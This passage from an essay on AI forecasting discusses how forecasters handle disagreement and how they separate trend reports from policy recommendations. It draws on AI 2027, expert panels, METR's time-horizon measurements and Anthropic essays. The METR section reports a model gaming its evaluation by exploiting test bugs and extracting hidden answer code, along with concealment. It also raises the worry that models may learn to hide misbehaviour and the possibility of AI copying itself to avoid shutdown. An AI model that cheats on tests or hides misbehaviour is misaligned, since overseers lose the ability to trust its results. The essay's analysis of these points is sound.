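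They also disagreed about whether anyone should act on such a model. titotal thought nobody should base life decisions on a forecast with neither a strong theory nor a good fit to past data, and recommended plans that would survive extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that people can't avoid the question, because someone deciding whether to go to law school must guess whether the degree will still be worth having. Refusing to name a probability, he argued, often amounts to assuming that AGI is far away. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response from outside the project, accepts titotal's technical points but finds his philosophical conclusions overconfident. Lifland is right that the student needs an estimate, but it doesn't have to be precise to the month. She can judge roughly how much weight to give this one from the fact that its median moved 27 months after two people checked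 the code.

Another disagreement, which no bug fix could settle, was over how much AI could speed up research. The writer Steve Newman noticed that the project expected a speedup of about 250 times on the way to superintelligence, which requires nearly every part of the work to speed up that much. If 0.4% of the work stayed at the old speed, the total could never improve by more than a factor of 250, even if everything else became instantaneous. The AI Futures Project endorsed a reply from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argued that an AI better than the best human researchers would not have to leave any tasks to slower people, but conceded that a shortage of computing power for experiments could matter a great deal. Readers could see from the exchange that the two sides needed to find out how much more a better researcher can learn from the same computers.

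### Payments for errors, and bets

titotal and Johnson each received $500 under a programme that the AI Futures Project had announced with the scenario. It offered $100 for an error, and at least $250 to anyone who changed the writers' minds so much that they would have written a substantially different story. It also invited people to bet against its forecasts. Early on, the project confirmed two bets:

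- Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that there would be no superhuman coder by the end of 2028, with Guillermo Rauch as judge.
- Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. He pays $800 if he is wrong, as of April 2028, and receives $100 if he is right. The possible judges include Mowshowitz, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the three best AI models of the day.

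The odds people accept show how confident they are. Kulveit would lose money on average unless he had at least an 89% chance of being right (800/900). The bet with Basch makes sense for the project only if the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2028 is above 50%. That was roughly Kokotajlo's view, but Lifland, whose median was 2030, should have preferred Basch's side, so a bet made in an organisation's name can hide disagreement among its members, just as an average can.

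The payments bought useful work cheaply. titotal's critique was almost as long as the document it examined, and few people would do that much checking for $500 unless they already wanted to. The project also decided for itself what counted as an error. An outside referee would make the offer more convincing to critics who expected to be dismissed.

### What a panel's median leaves out

The Forecasting Research Institute measures disagreement on a much larger scale. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, launched in June 2025, repeatedly surveys computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers.

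In the survey of April and May 2026, the institute asked when AGI would exist. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

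"Experts expect AGI by 2050" would be a bad summary. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the chance of it by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. Since experts put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065, that happens in the later 2050s. (Multiplying medians from a panel is only approximate, because the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other.)

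The experts also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, again assuming that it arrives this century. The 26 years between 2039 and 2065 seem to describe how unsure a typical expert is, which is different from how much experts disagree. Imagine two panels. On one, everybody expects AGI around 2045, give or take ten years. On the other, half are sure of 2035 and half are sure of 2055. If someone picks a panellist at random and then draws a year from that person's forecast, the spread is the same for both panels, because

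total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average dates.

All the variance on the first panel comes from each member's own uncertainty, so the panel needs more evidence about AI. On the second panel, it comes entirely from disagreement between members who are each certain of their own date. They should talk to one another, because at least half of them are wrong.

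Experts on the institute's panel disagree widely about whether AI will help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of unsolved problems in mathematics. When the institute asked how likely AI was to help substantially in solving one by 2040, the middle half of experts gave answers from 30% to 81%. A tenth of the experts said 95% or more, and another tenth said 10% or less.

A small change in the average can also hide disagreement. Panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. But among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their rating by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

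People can also agree on a number for different reasons, as the panel's written explanations in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* showed. If one expert gives 30% because she doubts the technology and another gives 30% because he expects strict laws, their forecasts will diverge as soon as a law passes.

A questionnaire can exclude dissenting forecasts. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s…* (November 2025) criticised a question about three scenarios for 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. The critic argued that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, so a respondent who expected much less had no suitable answer.

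The institute also wrongly presented the answers to the same question as the chance of each scenario. It had asked what share of panellists would eventually choose each scenario as the best match. A forecaster could answer 25% for rapid progress because they were certain that the result would be ambiguous and that a quarter of panellists would call it rapid, or because they saw a one in four chance of progress so fast that everybody would call it rapid. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report and its post after readers objected, and titotal wrote a full explanation of the mistake.

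Summaries also leave out dissent. In February 2026, the institute published a survey that asked when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting test. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's blog post was much more bullish than the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but readers can easily check the complaint because the institute published both documents.

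### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The institute also tested whether discussion would reduce disagreement. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 people who were very worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and 11 who were not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the eight-week project, in which participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the typical worried participant spent 31 hours. The table gives each group's median answer.

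| Question | Sceptics | Worried group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

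Many participants who changed their forecasts said the project's arguments were not the reason. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain why the forecasts changed so little. Different expectations about the next few years do not explain it either. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants.

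The deeper difference was in their starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the many large animals that died out after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. It was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the results suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, while a sceptic can point to the past. Another agreed, but replied that an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records.

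Both arguments rely heavily on 22 people whom the institute chose because they disagreed strongly. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the worried participants came through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from the effective altruism movement. People with such firm views may be the hardest to persuade. Academics who do research with their opponents also tend to keep their theories. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of such academics, about 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated.

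The debate was still useful to outsiders because it narrowed the disagreement to timing. The table shows that both groups expect very powerful AI this century and see a substantial risk of eventual harm, but disagree by four centuries about when people will lose control of events. A legislator who knew only the 0.12% and the 20% would instead conclude that one group was talking nonsense.

### A statement from two opposing camps

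Critics and forecasters can also jointly publish what they agree on. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" in the same month as *AI 2027*, and argued that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did. Later in 2025, they and the *AI 2027* team published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

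Both sides kept their views on how soon strong AGI is likely. But a minister who reads the statement learns something that an average of their timelines would not have shown, which is that she can support better monitoring of AI companies without first deciding which side is right about the timing.

### Does showing disagreement cost trust?

Forecasters have some reason to fear that people will ignore them if they are candid. Lifland hesitated to add the warning about intuitive judgement because he thought readers outside his community might conclude the forecast was useless.

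Numerical ranges seem to reduce readers' trust very little. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments, published in 2020, with 5,780 people in all, including readers of the BBC News website. They gave participants figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, and told some of them how uncertain the figures were. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and their sources fell only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words instead of numbers.

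Reporting disagreement among forecasters is riskier than reporting error ranges or probabilities. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on science communication and found that reports of scientists disagreeing tended to have negative effects on audiences, whereas error ranges and probabilities had neutral or positive ones. An AI forecaster should therefore expect little harm from publishing a range such as 2039 to 2065, and more from reporting that half of forecasters think the other half are wrong.

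These experiments mostly measured whether people trusted a claim, not whether their trust was justified. If a panel is split between 5% and 60%, a reader who sees the split has good reason to trust its 35% forecast less. AI forecasters also have little to gain by hiding their disagreements, because readers can find a different predicted date within minutes. Forecasters can limit the loss of trust by explaining why they disagree and by starting with what both sides accept, as the *Asterisk* statement did.

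### Who gets to dissent

All eight sources of forecasts, counting AI companies as one, let some disagreement show, but they draw on different people.

| Body | Dissent it publishes | Who disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project | Members' own dates, replies to critics, a joint statement | Forecasters, modellers, AI researchers |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Spread of answers, written reasons, a structured debate | Experts and superforecasters |
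| Epoch AI | Individual weights in an older comparison | People it invited |
| Metaculus | Spread of forecasts, users' comments | Anyone who registers |
| AI Impacts | Spread of survey answers | AI researchers |
| METR | A pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute | Experts and superforecasters |
| International AI Safety Report | Both groups' answers from that survey | The same people |
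| AI companies (Anthropic and OpenAI) | Mostly remarks by individuals | Executives and staff |

The pilot survey produced the 20% and 8% median estimates of the chance that AI will soon make six years' progress in two. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) says one aim of the survey was to find where experts disagree most. The survey included only eight experts and ten superforecasters, so one or two different recruits could have changed either median.

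Published disagreements among forecasters include almost no scholars of science and technology. Of the hundreds of people who reviewed *AI 2027*, the project names about 80. They include harsh critics of the AI industry's claims, such as Gary Marcus, but none of the critics of prediction whose arguments opened this subject. In a roundup of criticism a few weeks after publication, the project answered objections to its dates, its account of China and its view of the public, but not Saffron Huang's objection that the forecast might help bring about what it described. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to the scholars' perspective because they stress how slowly institutions adopt new tools, but they too were arguing about what will happen.

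A person can win a bet or collect $100 for an error only by disputing something inside the forecast. This excludes critics who think the question directs attention to the wrong subject, since they have found no error and have no rival date to offer. A forecaster who wanted to hear from them could pay one to write a page, give up the right to edit it, and print it beside the headline number. The panels could make a smaller change by adding an option to every question for respondents who think the question has no useful answer, and publishing how many chose that option and why.

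## Separating trend reports from recommendations

The critics' fourth demand is that forecasters keep what they expect apart from what they want, and publish both. To do that, a forecaster has to notice which of four kinds of statement she is making:

- A measurement reports what somebody observed, by a stated method.
- An extrapolation extends observations into the future. Probabilities belong here too, because they are claims about what will happen, even if they rest mostly on the forecaster's opinion.
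- A judgement of what matters ranks outcomes as better, worse or more urgent.
- A recommendation names something that somebody should do.

Readers can check a measurement by counting more carefully, and an extrapolation by waiting to see what happens. Neither method can settle a value judgment, such as whether privacy matters more than convenience. A recommendation can be bad even if the measurements, extrapolations and value judgments behind it are right, because the remedy might not work or its drawbacks might outweigh its benefits.

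Suppose Northgate Forecasts, the invented group, had opened its report on bank complaints like this:

> AI agents are taking over complaints at British banks. They already settle 12% of written complaints, four times the share of two years ago, and will soon settle most of them. Customers are losing the chance to be heard by a person, and Parliament must act before it is too late.

With each statement labelled, the paragraph might read:

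> We measured how many written complaints AI agents settled at the six banks that give us their records, counting a complaint as settled if the customer does not write again within 30 days. The share rose from 3% in the first half of 2024 to 12% in the first half of 2026. We extrapolate this trend in two ways. If the share keeps doubling every year, it will pass 50% in 2028, but if it keeps rising by 4.5 points a year, it will be only about 26% in the first half of 2029. We give a 35% chance that agents will settle most complaints by the end of 2029. We judge that customers lose something important when nobody at the bank reads their complaint, even if the agent's answer is correct. We therefore recommend that Parliament guarantee customers a hearing with a person, and we would still recommend this if agents settled only a quarter of complaints in 2029.

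The second version is longer and duller, but more useful to a legislator. She can see that the same two measurements fit very different futures, and that Northgate chose one of those futures when it wrote "will soon settle most of them." She also learns that Northgate's proposal doesn't depend on its forecast, so she can consider the proposal without first deciding whether the forecast is right. If the proposal did depend on the forecast, Northgate should say how low the probability would have to fall before it changed its mind.

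### METR's three answers for one model

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's estimates of about 11 and more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol differ only in how it treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR also published a third estimate, which leaves the cheating out:

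| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so the middle row says very little about the model.

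The same post also contains judgements. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's cheating and concealment, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. But METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. Both views are reasonable, but together they mean that a reader can't tell from the amount of visible misbehaviour alone whether to worry more or less. The reassurance is therefore a much weaker claim than the cheating rate.

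People have misread METR's chart of time horizons despite METR's caution. After the original study came out in 2025, many readers took it as confirmation that AI capable of replacing most workers would arrive within five years. According to *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, the study provides little evidence about AGI, except some against the most aggressive forecasts. Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, blamed social media posts, because METR had not claimed that its findings applied to tasks in general. In an interview that Derek Thompson quotes, Sydney Von Arx of METR's technical staff agreed that people were "reading too much into the graph".

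METR (2026) published a reply in January by Thomas Kwa, one of the study's main authors. He corrected several misreadings:

- A time horizon is not how long an AI can work by itself. It is the amount of human labour that the AI can replace with a 50% success rate, and the AI usually works much faster than a person.
- It is not precise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and Kwa had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.
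- It does not carry over to other kinds of work. Time horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.
- It does not mean that people can hand over every shorter task. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

Kwa still stood by the slope of the long-run trend, one doubling every six to seven months, and by the date it implied for a time horizon of one working month, 2030. He was much warier of longer extrapolations. He noted that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing one assumption about how growth speeds up can move the forecast date for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

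METR also tells readers when it changes the test itself, which can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, and that the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies task selection as the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of any reasonable choice of statistics. The test still had only about 230 tasks, none of them longer than 30 hours.

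These caveats tend to get lost when others reuse the numbers. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which republishes them, says in its summary that a model's result depends on "the longest task that the model can complete", without mentioning the 50% success rate. In a forum discussion, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a reply apparently from METR's staff conceded that the real fix was probably a better way to present the uncertainty. One easy improvement would be to quote the interval ("between 5 and 40 hours") instead of the single figure ("11.3 hours"), which is easier to turn into a prophecy.

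Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has been far less restrained when speaking for herself. In *The most important graph in AI right now*, a February 2025 interview, she said that if she counted as an expert, she was "an expert telling you you should freak out". Her warning is clearly not a measurement, and because it is kept out of METR's test reports, people who disagree with her can still use the reports.

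### Reviews and surveys that leave the choice to others

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. It describes ways for developers and governments to manage the risks, along with the evidence on how well each works, and leaves the choice to governments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a similar rule that its reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Such a rule makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same account of the evidence.

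The rule doesn't prevent the report's contributors from giving advice elsewhere. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, signed an open letter in 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The front page of *AI 2027* also carries his recommendation to read it. A reader who distrusts the report because of his politics can at least check whether it contains any of his proposals.

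Epoch AI makes no policy recommendations. The Forecasting Research Institute, Metaculus and AI Impacts mainly reveal what they consider important through their choice of questions. If a survey had ten questions about human extinction and one about wages, readers would reasonably assume that its designers thought extinction mattered more, whatever the answers were.

### A forecast in 2025 and a plan in 2026

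In the introduction to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project tried to separate its forecast from its advice, writing that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal was predictive accuracy. A footnote, which a defender quotes in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, says that people sometimes mix prediction and recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that the writers "emphatically are not doing this". The footnote answers a charge about the writers' intentions, but not the critics' main worry, because a forecast can fulfil itself without anybody intending it to.

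*AI 2027* includes a little advice, but only in one parenthesis in a very long document. In a box titled "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation", the writers say they do not endorse many of the choices in either ending, but add in parentheses that slowing down is better than racing. They promise proper recommendations in later work and link to an opinion article that previews them.

The recommendations came in July 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". It describes what the writers think should happen and consider plausible enough to aim for. In the plan, America and China verify each other's slowdown, and AI companies share information. Kokotajlo told Axios that the companies should share "everything but the model weights", which are the numbers a model learns in training.

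Calling the whole document a recommendation hides how much prediction it contains. The writers predict that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the two governments did nothing, and they use an economic model to estimate that the world economy would grow roughly 200-fold during the 2030s even with strict limits on AI. One reader objected in the comments that the plan seemed to assume American leaders would see AI much as AI safety researchers do by 2028, and that it left out the possibility of the government taking over the AI companies. The reader asked the team to at least list its political assumptions. Anyone who writes a plan as a story could include separate lists of what they want people to do and what they expect to happen as a result.

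Kokotajlo admits that the plan may not be adopted. "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good", he told Axios, even if the audience probably won't listen. That is a fair reason to recommend the best plan, but governments often adopt only part of a plan. If America slowed down and China did not, the result might be worse than if neither had. The project should therefore also forecast the effects of partial adoption. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, say the interview covers the most likely alternatives to the plan, both good and disastrous, which is a first step towards such forecasts.

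### Companies that put progress and proposals in one essay

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay about AI systems that help to build their successors, contains all four kinds of statement. The table gives an example of each from the essay, except for the recommendation, which comes from a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

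| Kind of statement | What Anthropic wrote | Important qualification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement | The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity |
| Extrapolation | In 2027, AI could do tasks that take a person weeks | Only if the trend holds |
| Judgement of what matters | Futures in which progress continues are more worrying than one in which it stalls | They would leave less time to prepare |
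| Recommendation | The world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development | Having the option does not commit anyone to using it |

The eightfold increase appears near the top of the essay, but the warning that it overstates the gain comes much later. The median estimate in a poll of 130 research staff was about four times as much output, and Anthropic thought even this was somewhat too high. The lower number would have been a fairer opening for an essay that goes on to argue for new powers to slow AI down.

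The extrapolation is better supported. Anthropic starts from a time horizon of 12 hours in early 2026 and a doubling time of four months, which would produce about 460 hours by the end of 2027, or more than 11 working weeks. With the older doubling time of seven months, the result would be 96 hours, still more than two working weeks. But Anthropic reports that one of its models was already "at the upper end" of what METR can measure, so checking the prediction will require longer tests.

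Anthropic's recommendation changed as others reported it. The headline of *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) says that Anthropic "urges a global pause on development", a much stronger demand than having the option to pause. Semafor similarly described *AI 2040* as advocating a temporary pause, although *AI 2040* recommends that companies keep advancing slowly. A forecaster can make this mistake less likely by stating what she is not recommending.

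Critics soon questioned Anthropic's sincerity. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*, David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, accused the company of warning of disaster while racing ahead. Marcus said that Anthropic wanted people to talk about an option it did not plan to take, and linked the proposal to its expected sale of shares to the public. The code figures could be right even if the proposal were insincere. But when a company with a financial interest in the subject publishes its data and proposal together, people who distrust the proposal have an easy excuse to ignore the data.

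Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, again combined a trend report with recommendations in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September. He claimed that AI systems across the industry were starting to improve themselves, and proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators regardless of what its competitors did. This commitment is a better answer to Marcus than more evidence about coding, because outsiders can see whether Anthropic keeps it.

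### Choosing what to measure already reflects values

A critic could object that no clean separation exists, because a forecaster's values affect what she measures and how. The philosopher Richard Rudner made a general version of this argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Before scientists accept a claim, they have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should demand much better evidence to conclude that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than to conclude that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

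Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could avoid the problem by reporting probabilities and letting other people decide how to act on them. Most forecasters try to do this. But Rudner had anticipated the reply, pointing out that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that the probability is right, which still requires her to decide when to stop checking it.

METR's work supports Rudner's point. Its staff chose mostly software and research tasks, which are useful for judging whether AI could automate AI research. Someone more worried about the future of care homes would test whether robots can help people get dressed. Kwa mentions that one model's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A famous chart of coffee-making would have left a very different impression of AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that METR based its human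 completion times on a small, biased sample of its peers, and that it was less open about this than about how unrealistic its tasks are.

The best reply is to state these choices and show how much they matter. They differ enormously in importance:

| Choice | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Which kind of average to take when several people have done the same task | About 25% on the average human time |
| Whether to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success or failure | More than 20-fold on its time horizon |
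| Whether to test software work or tasks that involve looking at a screen | 40-fold to 100-fold on time horizons |

A forecaster who listed every choice would bury the important ones, so she should start with those that would change the result most. For each, she can give the result under the alternative, as METR did with cheating, and explain why she preferred her own method. Northgate, for instance, would need to explain its 30-day rule, because the rule counts a complaint as settled even when the customer has given up in frustration. If Northgate instead asked customers whether they were satisfied, the share might be 7% rather than 12%.

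Stating the choices doesn't satisfy critics who think forecasters direct attention to the wrong subject. METR can explain why it tests software, but it has no numbers for work it never tested, and readers will keep discussing the chart that exists. Still, the objection shows only that measurements and values overlap, not that labels are useless. A hospital's choice to count deaths instead of pain reflects its values, but the number of deaths doesn't depend on whether the person counting wants a bigger budget.

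### Do recommendations cost scientists credibility?

Forecasters often keep quiet about policy because they think advocacy would make readers trust them less. Experiments suggest that the effect on trust depends on what they advocate and who their readers are.

John Kotcher and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, showed 1,235 Americans one of six versions of a social media post by an invented climate scientist. The versions ranged from a report of a finding to a call for a particular policy. People found the scientist about equally credible in five of them, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists in general did not differ significantly between versions.

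Floyd Jiuyun Zhang (2023) found a clearer harm in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. The scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and in a study of 4,260 Americans, Zhang told some of them about it. Donald Trump's supporters who were told trusted the journal much less, and fewer of them asked to see its articles about vaccines. They also trusted scientists in general less. The endorsement hardly increased Biden supporters' trust in the journal and did little to change anyone's view of the candidates.

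Most AI forecasters risk losing less trust than *Nature* did, because proposing a safety test is less partisan than endorsing a candidate. But a campaign to delay superintelligence for ten years is more controversial than a limit on power station emissions. The two studies suggest that people who dislike a proposal are the most likely to lose trust in whoever makes it. Those people may include the officials and executives the forecaster most wants to reach.

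In *Values in environmental research*, Kevin Elliott and colleagues (2017) described a scientist assessing the chemical bisphenol A and varied whether he acknowledged his values. They found preliminary evidence that acknowledging them could reduce his credibility. The effect depended on whether readers shared the values, whether his conclusion went against them, and whether he recommended a policy. Readers may therefore trust a forecaster who states her choices less than one who hides them. This is a reason to explain the choices well, but it doesn't justify hiding them, because readers who later discover her values will find that they were misled.

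### When to publish the proposals

The critics' demands can conflict. Saffron Huang wanted *AI 2027* to show what people could do to change its course, and strictly separating forecasts from advice might leave that out. In the Reboot conversation, her interviewer compared the scenario to a climate scientist writing a novel about global warming and stopping there.

Forecasters can resolve most of the conflict by separating their forecasts of what a decision would do from their recommendations. Northgate's two conditional forecasts, 15% with a rule requiring human review and 40% without it, show regulators that they can change the outcome, but not whether they should. A bank that wants to save money and a charity that wants customers to be heard could both use these forecasts. The interviewer also asked what the writers wanted to happen. To answer that, they have to make a recommendation, which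 they can publish in three ways.

Publishing the forecast and the proposals together gives alarmed readers something to do right away. It also encourages the suspicion that the forecasters chose their dates to suit the proposals, as some people suspected Anthropic of doing. It can take a long time, too. The AI Futures Project says it spent most of its time for a year on *AI 2040*. If the team had held back *AI 2027* until that plan was ready, more than a year of its predictions would have been about the past, and it could not have earned credit for them. Following Huang's suggestion would have taken little time only if the team had settled for a page or two of proposals, which would probably have been enough to answer her.

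Publishing the forecast first prevents anyone from later adjusting it to fit the advice. Kokotajlo also expected this order to make the advice easier to understand. But the advice came out 15 months after the forecast, and Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. If a reader like Vance concluded from the story that America had to win the race, the project had no plan of its own to offer as an alternative until the following summer.

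Leaving the proposals to a different organisation protects the measurements best. People who think *AI 2040* is foolish have no reason to stop using METR's data. But the organisation making the proposals may drop the caveats, as people who shared METR's chart did. The organisation that produced the data could reduce this risk by offering to check descriptions of it before publication, without commenting on the recommendations.

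A group that wants to publish both a forecast and recommendations could write them in sequence and release them together. Northgate could finish its forecast, leave a dated copy with someone outside the group, and only then start drafting proposals. It would publish the two as separate, linked documents on the same day and explain any changes it had made to the forecast in between. Readers would get the advice along with the warning, and could check that the forecast came first. They still couldn't be sure that Northgate's hopes hadn't influenced the forecast, since its staff had wanted a guaranteed human hearing long before they started counting complaints.
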